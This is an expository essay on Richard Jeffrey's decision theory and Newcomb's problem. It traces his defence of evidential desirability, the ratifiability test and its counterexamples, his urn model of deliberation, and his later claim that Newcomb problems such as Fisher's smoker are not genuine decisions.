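# Richard Jeffrey's later view that Newcomb problems are not genuine decision problems

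## Jeffrey's theory, Newcomb's problem and the test of ratifiability, 1965 to 1990

Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher of probability and rational choice who taught at Princeton for most of his career. His first book, *The Logic of Decision* (1965), presents a theory of how to choose when you are unsure of the facts. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers took to refute that theory. Jeffrey kept returning to the puzzle for the rest of his life. He first defended his theory, then amended it, and in his last book, *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004), argued that Newcomb problems are not decision problems.

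### Acts as propositions

Before Jeffrey, the standard decision theory was Leonard Savage's, published in 1954. It distinguishes acts, states of the world and consequences. You assign probabilities to the states, because they are what you are unsure about, but not to your own acts. To find the merit of an act, you multiply the utility of its consequence in each state S by P(S) and add the results.

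Jeffrey put acts, states and consequences into a single space of propositions, as Joyce, in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, an encyclopedia entry, explains. To act is to make a proposition true. And because your act is a proposition like any other, you can have a probability for it while you are still making up your mind. Jeffrey also changed the weights. In place of P(S) he used P(S|A), the probability of the state on the supposition that you perform the act:

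des(A) = Σ P(S|A) × des(A & S), summing over the states S

This is the desirability of A, the utility you expect on the supposition that you perform it. Philosophers now use the name evidential decision theory for the rule that you should perform the act with the highest desirability.

The conditional weights matter when acts affect states. Titelbaum's textbook chapter on decision theory goes through Jeffrey's own example, in which a country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and its rival will do the same. War is worth −100 with the weapons and −50 without them; peace is worth 0 with them and 50 without. Disarming dominates arming, since it is better whether war comes or peace holds, and a careless reasoner would stop there. But someone who believes in deterrence gives war a probability of .1 if the country arms and .8 if it disarms. For that person, the desirability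 of arming is .1 × −100 + .9 × 0 = −10 and the desirability of disarming is .8 × −50 + .2 × 50 = −30, so arming is better. Savage avoided the careless reasoner's error by requiring that the problem be described with states that do not depend on the acts, but Jeffrey's formula works without that requirement.

The formula contains no causal terms, which Jeffrey thought was one of its main virtues. Any proposition can therefore have a desirability, whether or not you can do anything about it. In *Decision*, a later chapter that he put online, Jeffrey gives the example of preferring a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one. So desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. In the deterrence case, the act that would be good news also does good. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, suggests that in 1965 Jeffrey took this match for granted, assuming that if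 you are sure an act has no influence on a state, P(S|A) will equal P(S).

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick, who credited the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb, described a case in which that assumption fails. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices has already made a prediction about yours. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all this.

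Let A be taking both boxes, ¬A taking only the opaque box, and B the bad state, in which the opaque box is empty.

| | Opaque box empty (B) | Opaque box full (¬B) |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes (A) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only the opaque box (¬A) | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Write p for P(B|A) and p' for P(B|¬A), and suppose that you care only about money, each dollar counting the same. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case with p = .9 and p' = .1:

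des(A) = .9 × $1,000 + .1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

des(¬A) = .1 × $0 + .9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Taking one box is therefore better by a wide margin under the evidential rule. But the opaque box already either contains the money or does not, and in both columns of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

The predictor does not even have to be good. In general des(A) = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p, and des(¬A) = $1,000,000 − $1,000,000p'. Subtract the one from the other, and write β for p − p':

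des(¬A) − des(A) = $1,000,000β − $1,000

Taking one box has the higher desirability whenever β is greater than .001. If p = .501 and p' = .499, you trust the predictor barely more than a coin, yet the desirabilities are $501,000 for one box and $500,000 for two. Jeffrey himself pointed out that the predictor's near-perfect record in Nozick's story is a distraction, because "a tiny bit will do".

Philosophers who thought it obvious that you should take both boxes concluded that Jeffrey had chosen the wrong weights. During the 1970s and early 1980s, Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and Brian Skyrms worked out versions of what became causal decision theory, the rule that you should weigh outcomes by what your act would bring about, not by what it indicates. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), which opens the reissue of a book on the subject by Ellery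 Eells, the versions are equivalent, given a few further assumptions. In a simple case like this one, you pick states that your act cannot influence and weight them by their plain probabilities P(S), as Savage did. Taking both boxes then comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever probability you give to B, since it is $1,000 ahead in each state.

The term "Newcomb problem" now covers any case in which an act is evidence of a state it does not cause, so that the evidential and causal rules conflict. Some evidential decision theorists accept the result and take one box. Jeffrey agreed with the causal theorists that you should take both, but he did not think a theory needed causal notions to give that answer. He therefore had to derive it from a theory without them.

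### The 1981 defence

His first attempt, "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981), keeps the formula and addresses which probabilities you should put into it. What counts, in a phrase Huttegger quotes, is "my credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation", because you do not act on the beliefs you had at the start. At the start, your act is evidence about the prediction. But whatever the predictor noticed about you had to influence your act through your beliefs and desires, and by the end you know what those are, so the act gives you no further evidence. Eells developed this idea into a detailed theory of "metatickles". In the formula above, p and p' have converged, β has fallen below .001, and desirability itself now favours two boxes. When β reaches zero, the margin is $1,000, the same as on the causal rule.

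Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, found two difficulties with the idea that deliberation brings p and p' together. First, at the end of deliberation you are certain of one act, so the other has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. You can only ask what values the desirabilities approach as the end comes near. Second, they may approach the wrong values, which Skyrms proved with a case he called the Nice Demon.

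The demon, whom you regard as infallible, has predicted which of two acts you will perform. If you do as predicted, you receive 1 unit for act 1 or 2 units for act 2. Otherwise you receive nothing. You start out .9 confident that the demon predicted act 1, and you give a mismatch between prediction and act zero probability. You cannot coherently raise that probability later, because a clever bettor could then exploit you for a certain profit. The desirabilities of acts 1 and 2 therefore stay at 1 and 2 right up to the end. Suppose that you nevertheless settle on act 1. You are then sure that the demon predicted act 1, in which case act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays nothing. The causal rule therefore favors act 1, even though act 2 still has the higher desirability. Skyrms concludes that no coherent model of deliberation in which the conditional probabilities change continuously makes the two rules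 agree from every starting point.

Huttegger makes a more basic complaint, which would stand even if one ruled out the demon by objecting that nobody should regard a predictor as infallible. Jeffrey had not said how you get from the initial beliefs to the final ones, and until someone does, the claim that the final ones behave well has not been established.

### Ratifiability

For the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) Jeffrey changed the rule itself. The new slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Behind it is a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. Write dA for the proposition that your final decision is to do A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative X,

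des(A | dA) ≥ des(X | dA)

Supposing that you have decided on A, you compare actually doing A with doing something else. If A still looks best, it passes.

The comparison makes sense only if you might fail to do what you have decided to do. Changing your mind does not count, because the comparison assumes that your decision is final. Jeffrey had in mind mishaps such as a brain haemorrhage that prevents you from confessing to a crime after you have decided to confess, or a truth drug that someone slips you after you have decided to keep quiet. Such mishaps are very unlikely, but the test requires only that their probability is above zero.

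In Newcomb's problem, your decision to take one box is as good a sign of what the predictor foresaw as the act of taking it. Once you suppose the decision, as the ratifiability test requires, the act gives you no further evidence about the opaque box. The decision therefore screens off the act from the state. If we apply Huttegger's figures to decisions, the opaque box is empty with probability .9 if you have decided to take both boxes and .1 if you have decided to take one.

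| Final decision you suppose | Desirability of then taking both | Desirability of then taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| One box | $901,000 | $900,000 |

The decision to take one box fails the test of ratifiability because, once you have made it, you would do better to take the other box as well. The decision to take both passes. Jeffrey thus reached his two-box answer with a rule that contains no causal term.

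In the version Joyce describes, you then pick the act with the highest desirability among those that pass. In Newcomb's problem only one act passes, so this further step doesn't affect the choice.

### Why Jeffrey gave the test up

Jeffrey himself printed the case that caused trouble for ratifiability. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes it from page 20 of the 1983 edition, where Jeffrey credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with suggesting it. Years later, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases" and cited page 20 of the 1990 paperback, so presumably he still had van Fraassen's case in mind.

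This problem is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, which Jeffrey had used to show what the ratifiability test could do. You are one of two prisoners who must decide separately whether to confess. The figures are your years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −4 | 0 |
| You stay silent | −10 | −1 |

You think you and the other prisoner are so alike that your choice is strong evidence of theirs. Maximizing desirability then means staying silent, which has a desirability of about −1, against about −4 for confessing. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice, since confessing is better for you whatever the other prisoner does. The ratifiability test corrects it if your decision screens off your performance from the other prisoner's choice. If you have decided to confess, the other prisoner is almost certainly confessing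 too, whatever you actually say, so confessing gives −4 and silence gives −10. If you have decided to stay silent, the other prisoner is almost certainly silent too, so confessing gives 0 and silence gives −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice.

In van Fraassen's variant, the influences that would keep you from confessing after you had decided to are "likely to work on him, too". Your performance therefore remains a clue to the other prisoner's performance even after you have supposed your decision. If you decide to confess and do so, the other prisoner also confesses, and you get about −4. If something stops you, it stops the other prisoner as well, and you get about −1. So the decision to confess fails the ratifiability test, and by the same figures the decision to stay silent passes. Jeffrey still believed that you should confess, so he had to blame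 the test.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees which boxes you will actually take, even by a slip of the hand, and not just what you will decide, then p and p' stay at .9 and .1 whichever decision you suppose you have made. One-boxing then becomes the ratifiable choice, with an expected payoff of $900,000 against $101,000 for two-boxing.

Jeffrey seems to have noticed the problem late. Sobel believes that he still trusted the test in 1981 and lost confidence in it while finishing the second edition. Jeffrey admits in its preface, with an "alas!", that the new rule does not get every case right. Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is plausible, because it is unclear why a prisoner would think that a haemorrhage will strike him only if it also strikes the other prisoner. But a general rule has to work in unlikely cases too, and Sobel also had a more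 ordinary example.

You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure that it has sold out. You also believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that you will go to the lobby only if the flash influences you. The sensible choice is to stay in your seat. But suppose you have decided to stay. If you then found yourself walking to the lobby anyway, that would be strong evidence that there was popcorn. On that supposition going looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, so the test favours going even though the popcorn has almost certainly sold out. This example does not need a coincidence of haemorrhages to explain why you might act against your decision, because a hidden signal might plausibly influence a suggestible person.

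Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey fell back on restricting the test to cases where the decision does screen off the act. Rabinowicz then built a case that meets this restriction but in which the test and the causal rule still give different answers. Two travellers who cannot communicate want to meet. Each must go left, right or straight on, and they will meet only if both go straight on or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll. The two are nearly psychological twins, and in the past they have mostly both gone left and missed each other. You should therefore expect the other to go left again, so by the causal rule you should go right. But if you have decided to go right, your twin has probably decided the same, and you would do better to go left, so going right fails the test. Going left fails for the matching reason, and only going straight on passes.

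Some problems have no ratifiable act. Jeffrey guessed that this could happen only to someone with pathological beliefs or preferences, but Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives an example that involves neither. You may open a black box or a white one, and a reliable predictor has put the larger prize in whichever box she expects you to leave shut. Whichever box you decide to open, the other then looks better. In a variant, you may also open neither box and collect one cent, and both boxes are empty if the predictor foresaw that choice. Opening neither is then the only ratifiable act, because if you suppose you have decided on it, both boxes are almost certainly empty and the cent is the best you can get. Yet if you do open a box, you can expect the predictor to have foreseen that and to have left at least a dollar inside.

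How much of this should have worried Jeffrey is debatable. Van Fraassen's case, at least, depends on how you define the test. Skyrms points out that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely within his own system, and proposes a definition that does not rely on slips. To test an act A, you suppose that you will do A and find the probabilities of the states that your acts cannot influence. You then use those same probabilities to evaluate A and every rival to it. In van Fraassen's dilemma, supposing that you confess makes it nearly certain that the other confesses. If you hold that probability fixed, silence is worth −10 and confessing −4, so confessing is ratifiable after all.

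But this repair requires a causal judgement, because to hold the states fixed while you vary the act, you must first know which states you cannot influence. Holding those states fixed is also exactly how causal decision theorists compare acts. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, concluded similarly in 2007 that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not compelling, but that the valid ratifiability arguments already presuppose causal decision theory. If he is right, the test could never have done what Jeffrey wanted, regardless of van Fraassen's prisoners example. Many causal decision theorists, who had no objection to causal notions, adopted ratifiability in their own theories.

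## An urn model of prediction and a test for causal belief, 1988 to 1993

In the ratifiability test, you suppose that you have already decided. In his next attempt at Newcomb's problem, *How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem* (1988), Jeffrey turned to how your probabilities might change while you are deciding. "Probabilizing" is his word for judging something probable without believing or disbelieving it. If your odds on rain today are 7:3, you neither assert nor deny that it will rain, but you have an opinion you can act on.

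### The urn

Jeffrey restates the model in his online chapter. An urn holds tickets marked "2" and "1" in an unknown proportion. You draw a ticket, and its number fixes how many boxes you take. The predictor draws independently from the same urn, and that ticket fixes the prediction. Neither draw influences the other, but yours is evidence about what is in the urn, and therefore about the predictor's draw. The urn represents whatever inclines you to your choice and also guides the predictor. Jeffrey calls such a hidden condition a deep state, and admits that the model leaves it mysterious.

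Let x be the share of "2" tickets. If you knew x, your probability for A (you take both boxes) would be x, and so would your probability for B (the predictor expects that and leaves the opaque box empty). Your probability for A and B together would be x². Since you do not know x, you average over its possible values, weighting each by a density f(x):

P(A) = P(B) = ∫ x f(x) dx

P(A & B) = ∫ x² f(x) dx

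Your opinion starts flat, with the same density at every value of x from 0 to 1, so the integrals are 1/2 and 1/3. Dividing the second by the first gives p = P(B|A) = 2/3. Subtracting 1/3 from 1/2 gives the probability of B without A, and dividing that by P(¬A) = 1/2 gives p' = P(B|¬A) = 1/3. So β = p − p' starts at 1/3, far above the .001 at which the two acts have equal desirability.

As you deliberate, your opinion about x shifts toward one end of the scale. If it shifts toward "2", the density becomes (t+1)xᵗ, where t measures how far you have got. You would have the same opinion if you had started flat and then watched someone draw t tickets, replacing each one, and every ticket was a "2". The integrals now give:

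P(A) = (t+1)/(t+2)

P(A & B) = (t+1)/(t+3)

p = (t+2)/(t+3)

p' = (t+1)/(t+3)

β = 1/(t+3)

If your opinion shifts toward "1" instead, the density is the mirror image, (t+1)(1−x)ᵗ. Then P(A) = 1/(t+2), p = 2/(t+3) and p' = 1/(t+3), so β is again 1/(t+3). It falls to .001 when t = 997.

| t | β | Moving toward two boxes: des(A) | des(¬A) | Moving toward one box: des(A) | des(¬A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
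| 0 | .3333 | $334,333 | $666,667 | $334,333 | $666,667 |
| 97 | .01 | $11,000 | $20,000 | $981,000 | $990,000 |
| 997 | .001 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| 9,997 | .0001 | $1,100 | $200 | $1,000,800 | $999,900 |

Beyond t = 997, taking both boxes is more desirable whichever way you are moving. The point at which the two acts are equally desirable depends on the size of the prizes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, that point would be β = .1, which you reach at t = 7.

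In a note, Jeffrey gives P(A) as (t+1)/(t+3), apparently by mistake, since that is the probability of A and B together. At t = 0 it would make your probability of taking both boxes 1/3, but it should be 1/2, because a flat opinion makes the two kinds of ticket equally likely. The mistake does not affect his formula for p or the figure of 997.

The model describes how you reach your final beliefs, something the 1981 defence left out. It also eases Skyrms's worry about undefined conditional probabilities. Both acts have positive probability however large t is, so both desirabilities are defined, and Jeffrey uses continuity to extend them to the moment of decision.

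The final row of the table can also serve as the ratifiability test. Taking both boxes looks better whether you are nearly certain that you will take both or nearly certain that you will take one. You do not have to imagine a brain haemorrhage that makes you act against your decision. Jeffrey presumably meant this when he later wrote, in a note that reappears in the 2004 book, that his papers of 1988 and 1993 recast ratifiability. He added in the same note that both papers still treated Newcomb problems as decision problems.

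The model includes no reason for your opinion to move either way. Jeffrey suggests measuring t in thousandths of a minute, so that you come to prefer two boxes after about a minute's thought. But throughout that minute taking one box has the higher desirability, by $332,333 at the start. If the act that looks better gains probability as you deliberate, as in Skyrms's models of deliberation, you will move toward one box. When your probability of taking both falls below 1/999, taking both will look better and you will move back. You would end up hovering around that point, almost certain to take one box. So the urn model shows that β can vanish during deliberation, but not that deliberating will lead you to take both boxes.

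### A mark of causal belief

In the urn story, you know that your draw does not influence the predictor's. Causal decision theorists add beliefs of that kind to their theory as an extra ingredient, but Jeffrey wanted to find them in your probabilities. In *Probability Kinematics and Causality* (1993), he asks what features of your probabilities show that you think one thing promotes another, rather than that the second promotes the first or that some third thing promotes both. He sets out to answer using terms from Skyrms's 1990 book on the dynamics of deliberation.

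The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Philosophy of Science Association's 1992 meeting, published in 1993. In the bibliography of *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, it is also dated 1993 but is listed as "Probability dynamics and causality", alongside another 1993 paper on causality. The online chapter's reference list shows that the "1993" in Jeffrey's note there is the proceedings paper.

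Jeffrey's question cannot be answered from correlation alone, because correlation is symmetric. Arntzenius (1990) begins *Physics and Common Causes* by observing that nobody cures an infection by sitting in a cold bath to lower their temperature. Suppose you think it as likely as not that a patient has an infection, and you give fever a probability of .9 if there is an infection and .1 if there is not. Then the probability of infection is .9 if there is a fever and .1 if there is not, so you cannot tell from these numbers which is the cause and which is the effect. In general, whenever E is more probable given C than given ¬C, C is also more probable given E than given ¬E.

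Jeffrey proposes looking at how you expect your probabilities to change. If you take C to promote E, then P(E|C) is greater than P(E|¬C), and both stay the same while P(C) varies. He calls this constancy "rigidity".

The term comes from probability kinematics, his earlier theory of learning. On the usual Bayesian account, you learn by becoming certain of some proposition and then adopting your old probabilities conditional on it. Jeffrey thought that experience often changes your opinions without making you certain of any such piece of evidence. Once, on Broadway, he and his wife saw police, cameramen and a slight man with a moustache, who came over and shook hands. By the end they had no doubt that he was Mayor Dinkins, but they could not have listed the sensations that convinced them. For such cases Jeffrey had a more general rule. If an experience changes your probability for C from P(C)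 to Q(C), and your probabilities conditional on C and on ¬C stay the same, then your new probability for any proposition E is

Q(E) = P(E|C)Q(C) + P(E|¬C)Q(¬C)

In mechanics, kinematics describes how linked parts move without considering forces, and treats the connecting rods as perfectly rigid. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities correspond to the rods, and he expected them to stay fixed only within limits, as real rods do. According to Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Jeffrey regarded probability kinematics and his decision theory as his two most important contributions to philosophy. His test for causal belief joins the two, because in a decision, deliberation changes the probabilities, starting with those of your acts.

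The country deciding whether to arm gives peace a probability of .9 if it arms and .2 if it disarms. If it believes that arming promotes peace, those two numbers should not change as its probability of arming rises from .5 to .9. The probability that it arms, given that there will be peace, must then rise from about .82 to .98.

Jeffrey describes such expectations with a kinematical map, the set of courses your probabilities could take during deliberation, as you see it. He compares it to a road map, whose lines show where an ordinary car can go. In the urn model, the map has two roads that start from the flat density and lead to opposite ends of the scale. The probability that the opaque box is empty, given that you take both boxes, changes along each road, as does β, so your choice fails the test for a cause of the prediction. But the probability of each draw is fixed given any particular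 mix of tickets, so by Jeffrey's test you regard the contents of the urn as promoting both the act and the prediction.

Jeffrey credits the idea to Arntzenius, who was writing about physics. Several philosophers had hoped to define the direction of causation by the fact that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Arntzenius argued that this fails in classical physics. In a deterministic world, every common cause has a later counterpart that occurs if and only if the cause did. This counterpart has the same probabilistic relations to the two effects, so it screens them off equally well. He suggested using probabilistic relations that don't depend on the initial probabilities. In a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, the probability of moving from one state to another can be constant in this way, but the probability of having come from a given state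 depends on where the process was likely to start. Jeffrey applied this idea to a person's opinions.

### Does rigidity explain causal belief?

A causal decision theorist can accept everything so far and still say that Jeffrey has the order of explanation backwards. Perhaps the country holds its probability of peace given arming fixed because it already believes that arming prevents war. Rigidity would then result from the causal belief, and you would need that belief to draw the map.

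In the fever case, suppose you glance at a thermometer in poor light, and your probability that the patient has a fever rises from .5 to .9. The glance told you nothing else, so the probability of infection stays at .9 given a fever and .1 given none. By Jeffrey's rule, your new probability for infection is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82. The probability of fever given infection has risen from .9 to about .99. The probabilities conditional on fever are therefore rigid and those conditional on infection are not, yet you still don't think that the fever causes the infection. If you had instead read a blood test for the infection, the probabilities conditional on infection would have been the rigid ones. When you learn from observation, rigidity shows which proposition the evidence bears on first, and that proposition can be an effect as easily as a cause.

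Jeffrey can answer that his test applies only to changes that come from deliberation. He says that, as a decision-maker, you treat the probabilities of your options as "inputs, driving the mechanism, not driven by it". This rules out the thermometer, but the restriction sounds causal. David Papineau, in *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* (1993), insists that an asymmetry meant to ground the direction of causation must be stated without the words "cause" and "effect". Jeffrey's formula meets this condition, but it is less clear that the notion of an act driving your other probabilities does.

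Huw Price also begins with the agent. *The Direction of Causation* (1992) argues that people project the direction of causation onto the world because they take their actions to be statistically independent of everything except what they come to call effects. But in Newcomb's problem, your choice is correlated with a prediction that has already been made. On Price's account, you seemingly must either give up the correlation or count the prediction as an effect of your choice. Jeffrey's test allows someone to accept the correlation and deny that the choice influences the prediction, because the test depends on whether the correlation will last through deliberation.

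Jeffrey asked what shows that you have a causal belief, and something can show a belief without explaining it. But he also wanted a decision theory without causal notions, and in the online chapter he maintains that causal talk, though useful as commentary, "does no work in the matter commented upon". This requires that you be able to draw your map without consulting your causal beliefs. The urn example does not establish that you can, because it starts with an account of how the two draws came about. Rigidity is a plausible description of how someone with causal beliefs will deliberate, but Jeffrey has not shown that causal belief consists in it.

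### The perfect predictor

Now suppose the urn contains only one kind of ticket, but you do not know which. Let r be your probability that the tickets are all marked "2". Then P(A) = r, and the predictor's ticket is certain to match yours. So p = 1 and p' = 0, and β is 1 for every r between 0 and 1. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, however sure you become of either act. As Jeffrey says, taking one box remains preferable up to the moment of decision.

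The contrast with the first urn comes from the spread of your opinion about x. Jeffrey notes that β is a regression coefficient, the covariance of A and B divided by P(A)P(¬A). In the urn model, the covariance equals the variance of x. With the flat density, the variance is 1/12 and P(A)P(¬A) is 1/4, so β is 1/3. As your opinion concentrates smoothly at one end of the scale, the variance shrinks faster than P(A)P(¬A), so β falls. If only the two extreme urns are possible, the variance is r(1−r), which equals P(A)P(¬A), so β stays at 1.

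This case is also awkward for the causal test. The probabilities conditional on your act are rigid, so by Jeffrey's criterion you treat your choice as promoting the prediction. But the probabilities conditional on the prediction are rigid too, so you treat the prediction as promoting your choice. This happens because, as Arntzenius notes in discussing deterministic worlds in *The Common Cause Principle*, events that determine each other have the same probabilistic relations with everything else. No test that uses only those relations can show which is the cause.

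Jeffrey replies that a β of 1 throughout deliberation makes sense in the abstract but is "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". Nozick's story supports him, since the prediction in it is only almost certainly correct. To give a mismatch zero probability, you would have to be willing to bet everything you own against one to win a penny. Once you allow any exceptions, β can fall. Suppose that 99 in 100 tickets are "2" in one possible urn, and 1 in 100 in the other. If you start out undecided between the urns, β is .96. As you become sure which urn it is, β tends to zero, but it is still about .49 when you are 99% sure that the tickets are mostly "2". It reaches .001 only when your doubt is down to about 1 in 97,000. Someone who believes in a very good predictor and deliberates in the ordinary way may therefore never reach the point at which taking two boxes looks better.

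The reply also conflicts with what Jeffrey says about rationality. In the same chapter he separates the structure of rational judgement, which is a matter of consistency, from whether particular probabilities suit the circumstances, and he says his theory covers only the first. Someone who is certain of a match has consistent probabilities. Jeffrey may call that certainty unreasonable, but for anyone who has it, his theory still ranks taking one box above taking two, while the causal rule ranks them the other way. His two-box answer therefore depends on a claim about which states of mind are realistic.

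## The final position: one box or two is not a choice, 1993 to 2004

The urn model gave Jeffrey a two-box answer, but only for people whose opinions shift in the right way while they deliberate. In the online chapter he kept the model but dropped that answer, aiming instead to "question the credentials of Newcomb problems as decision problems". He now holds that if you wonder whether you will take one box or two, you are wondering about a fact, not about what to do. Jeffrey (2004) goes through the same cases in the same order in *Subjective Probability*, under the heading "Supplements", in about the last ten pages before the references.

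It is hard to say exactly when Jeffrey changed his mind, but it was between a conference in 1992 and his death ten years later. His paper from that conference, published in 1993, still treated Newcomb problems as decisions. He does not list his other 1993 paper, "Causality in the Logic of Decision" (*Philosophical Topics*), among the works that accepted them as decisions, so it may already conclude that they are not.

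### What it takes to face a decision

The causal test already relied on the idea that, when you deliberate, changes in your act probabilities (your probabilities for performing each act) cause changes in your other probabilities. Jeffrey also uses this idea to say what a decision is. If you expect your probabilities for states of the world to change for any other reason, you face a question of fact rather than a decision.

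Suppose a smoker believes that smoking causes cancer. Let A be continuing to smoke and B getting cancer, with p = P(B|A) = .093 and p' = P(B|¬A) = .025. The smoker's probability for cancer is p × P(A) + p' × P(¬A). If P(A) falls from .62 to .05 as the smoker decides to quit, the probability of cancer falls from about .067 to about .028. Only the probability of the act changed, while p and p' stayed constant and so were rigid in the sense of the causal test.

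Ordinary decisions also have deep states, since something about you inclines you one way or the other. In these decisions, the deep state C affects the plain state B, the ordinary fact you care about, only through the act A. The act therefore screens off the deep state from the plain state. Once you know that you smoked, for example, learning what inclined you to smoke gives you no more information about cancer. In a Newcomb problem, the deep state influences the act and the plain state separately, so it screens off the act from the plain state. Let a and a' be the probabilities of A given C and given ¬C, and let b and b' be the probabilities of B given C and given ¬C. Jeffrey then argues as follows.

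1. You face a decision only if you expect your act probabilities to drive your probabilities for plain states.
2. If they do, p and p' stay constant while P(A) varies.
3. In a Newcomb problem a deep state drives both, so a, a', b and b' stay constant while P(C) varies.
4. If those four stay constant, p and p' do not.
5. So in a Newcomb problem you do not face a decision.

The fourth step is a matter of calculation. With c for P(C),

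p = (abc + a'b'(1−c)) / (ac + a'(1−c))

p' = ((1−a)bc + (1−a')b'(1−c)) / ((1−a)c + (1−a')(1−c))

When c reaches 1, p and p' both equal b, and when c reaches 0, both equal b'. The exception is when C settles the act completely, with a = 1 and a' = 0. Then p is always b and p' is always b', much as with the perfect predictor. Jeffrey rules this out by requiring that none of the four numbers be 0 or 1. Without that requirement, your decision would pass his test for being genuine if a gene dictated your behaviour outright, but fail if the gene merely inclined you, which seems the wrong way round.

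The argument depends mostly on its first step, which looks too strict. If you are deciding whether to go for a run and notice how reluctant you are, you may start to suspect that you are coming down with flu. Your probability for flu has risen because you learned something about your own inclinations, yet you are still deciding whether to run, and the suspicion is a good reason to stay at home. Jeffrey could answer that noticing your reluctance was an observation, and that deliberation resumed afterwards. But then a smoker can also notice a craving, revise their opinion about the gene, and go back to deliberating. That is close to the defence Jeffrey had offered in 1981, which treated Newcomb problems as genuine decisions.

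### Too much information

Jeffrey has a further argument that does not mention deep states. Newcomb problems seem ill posed, he writes, because they come with too much information about conditional probabilities. You learn that your act is good evidence of the prediction, and also that the prediction is good evidence of your act. Let q be P(A|B), the probability that you take both boxes given that the opaque box is empty. You can work out the probability of A and B together either as p × P(A) or as q × P(B). Likewise, the probability of B without A is both p' × P(¬A) and (1−q) × P(B). Divide one pair by the other and P(B) drops out:

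P(A) / P(¬A) = qp' / ((1−q)p)

So p, p' and q together fix the odds that you will take both boxes. If they are .9, .1 and .9, the odds are (.9 × .1) / (.1 × .9) = 1, and you must give taking both boxes a probability of exactly 1/2. But by the end of deliberation you are nearly certain of one act, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

In an ordinary decision, q changes. If p and p' stay at .9 and .1 while P(A) rises to .99, q becomes .891/.892, or about .999. If you instead hold fixed the reliability of the prediction as a guide to your act, keeping P(A|B) at .9 and P(A|¬B) at .1, your probability of taking both boxes must stay between .1 and .9, so you can never make up your mind.

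The argument works only if the problem fixes q, and Jeffrey concedes that the formula determines nothing unless all the values on the right are fixed. Nozick's version does not fix them. He asks you to believe that the being's prediction will almost certainly be correct, which concerns how often prediction and act match. If p = .9 and p' = .1, a match has probability .9 whatever your probability for A, and q can still vary. Whenever p is greater than p', q is also greater than P(A|¬B), but this inequality does not determine any odds.

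Someone could add to the story that nine in ten of the people whom the being expected to take both boxes did so, but the figures would describe earlier players. Together with p and p', they would fix the share of those players who took both boxes, and you might have reasons to think yourself untypical. Fixing the same kinds of probabilities would spoil an ordinary decision too. A country deciding whether to arm could not change its odds on arming if it had to hold constant its probability of having armed given war, along with its probabilities of war given each act. The probabilities that stay constant distinguish a Newcomb problem from an ordinary decision, and Jeffrey needs the argument from rigidity to establish which ones those are.

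### Fisher's smoker

Jeffrey's main example is more realistic than the boxes. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking and bronchial cancer have a common genetic cause. On this hypothesis, people with a certain gene variant are more likely to smoke and, independently, more likely to develop cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of a higher cancer risk but not a cause of it, so quitting would not lower the risk.

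Let C be having the bad variant. Jeffrey sets a = .9, a' = .5, b = .2, b' = .01 and P(C) = .3. So:

P(A) = .9 × .3 + .5 × .7 = .62

p = (.9 × .2 × .3 + .5 × .01 × .7) / .62 = .0575/.62 ≈ .093

p' = (.1 × .2 × .3 + .5 × .01 × .7) / .38 = .0095/.38 = .025

The utilities in the following table are a reconstruction that reproduces all the differences in desirability Jeffrey reports. They are 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer.

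| Your opinion about the gene | p | p' | des(continue) | des(quit) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) = .3 | .093 | .025 | 90.8 | 92.6 | −1.8 |
| Certain of the bad variant | .2 | .2 | 80.2 | 76 | +4.2 |
| Certain of the good variant | .01 | .01 | 99.01 | 94.05 | +4.96 |

At the start, quitting is more desirable by 1.8. If you knew which variant you had, continuing would be more desirable, whichever it was. You don't need to be certain, because with these utilities quitting is more desirable only while P(C) is between about .20 and .93. A genetic test might take you outside that range, but thinking harder about whether to smoke will not. Jeffrey therefore calls this a "quasi-decision problem", in which information about the gene changes your probabilities.

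The smoker who believes that smoking causes cancer can start with the same p and p', and so the same margin of 1.8 in favour of quitting. For that smoker, the margin lasts through deliberation and is a good reason to quit.

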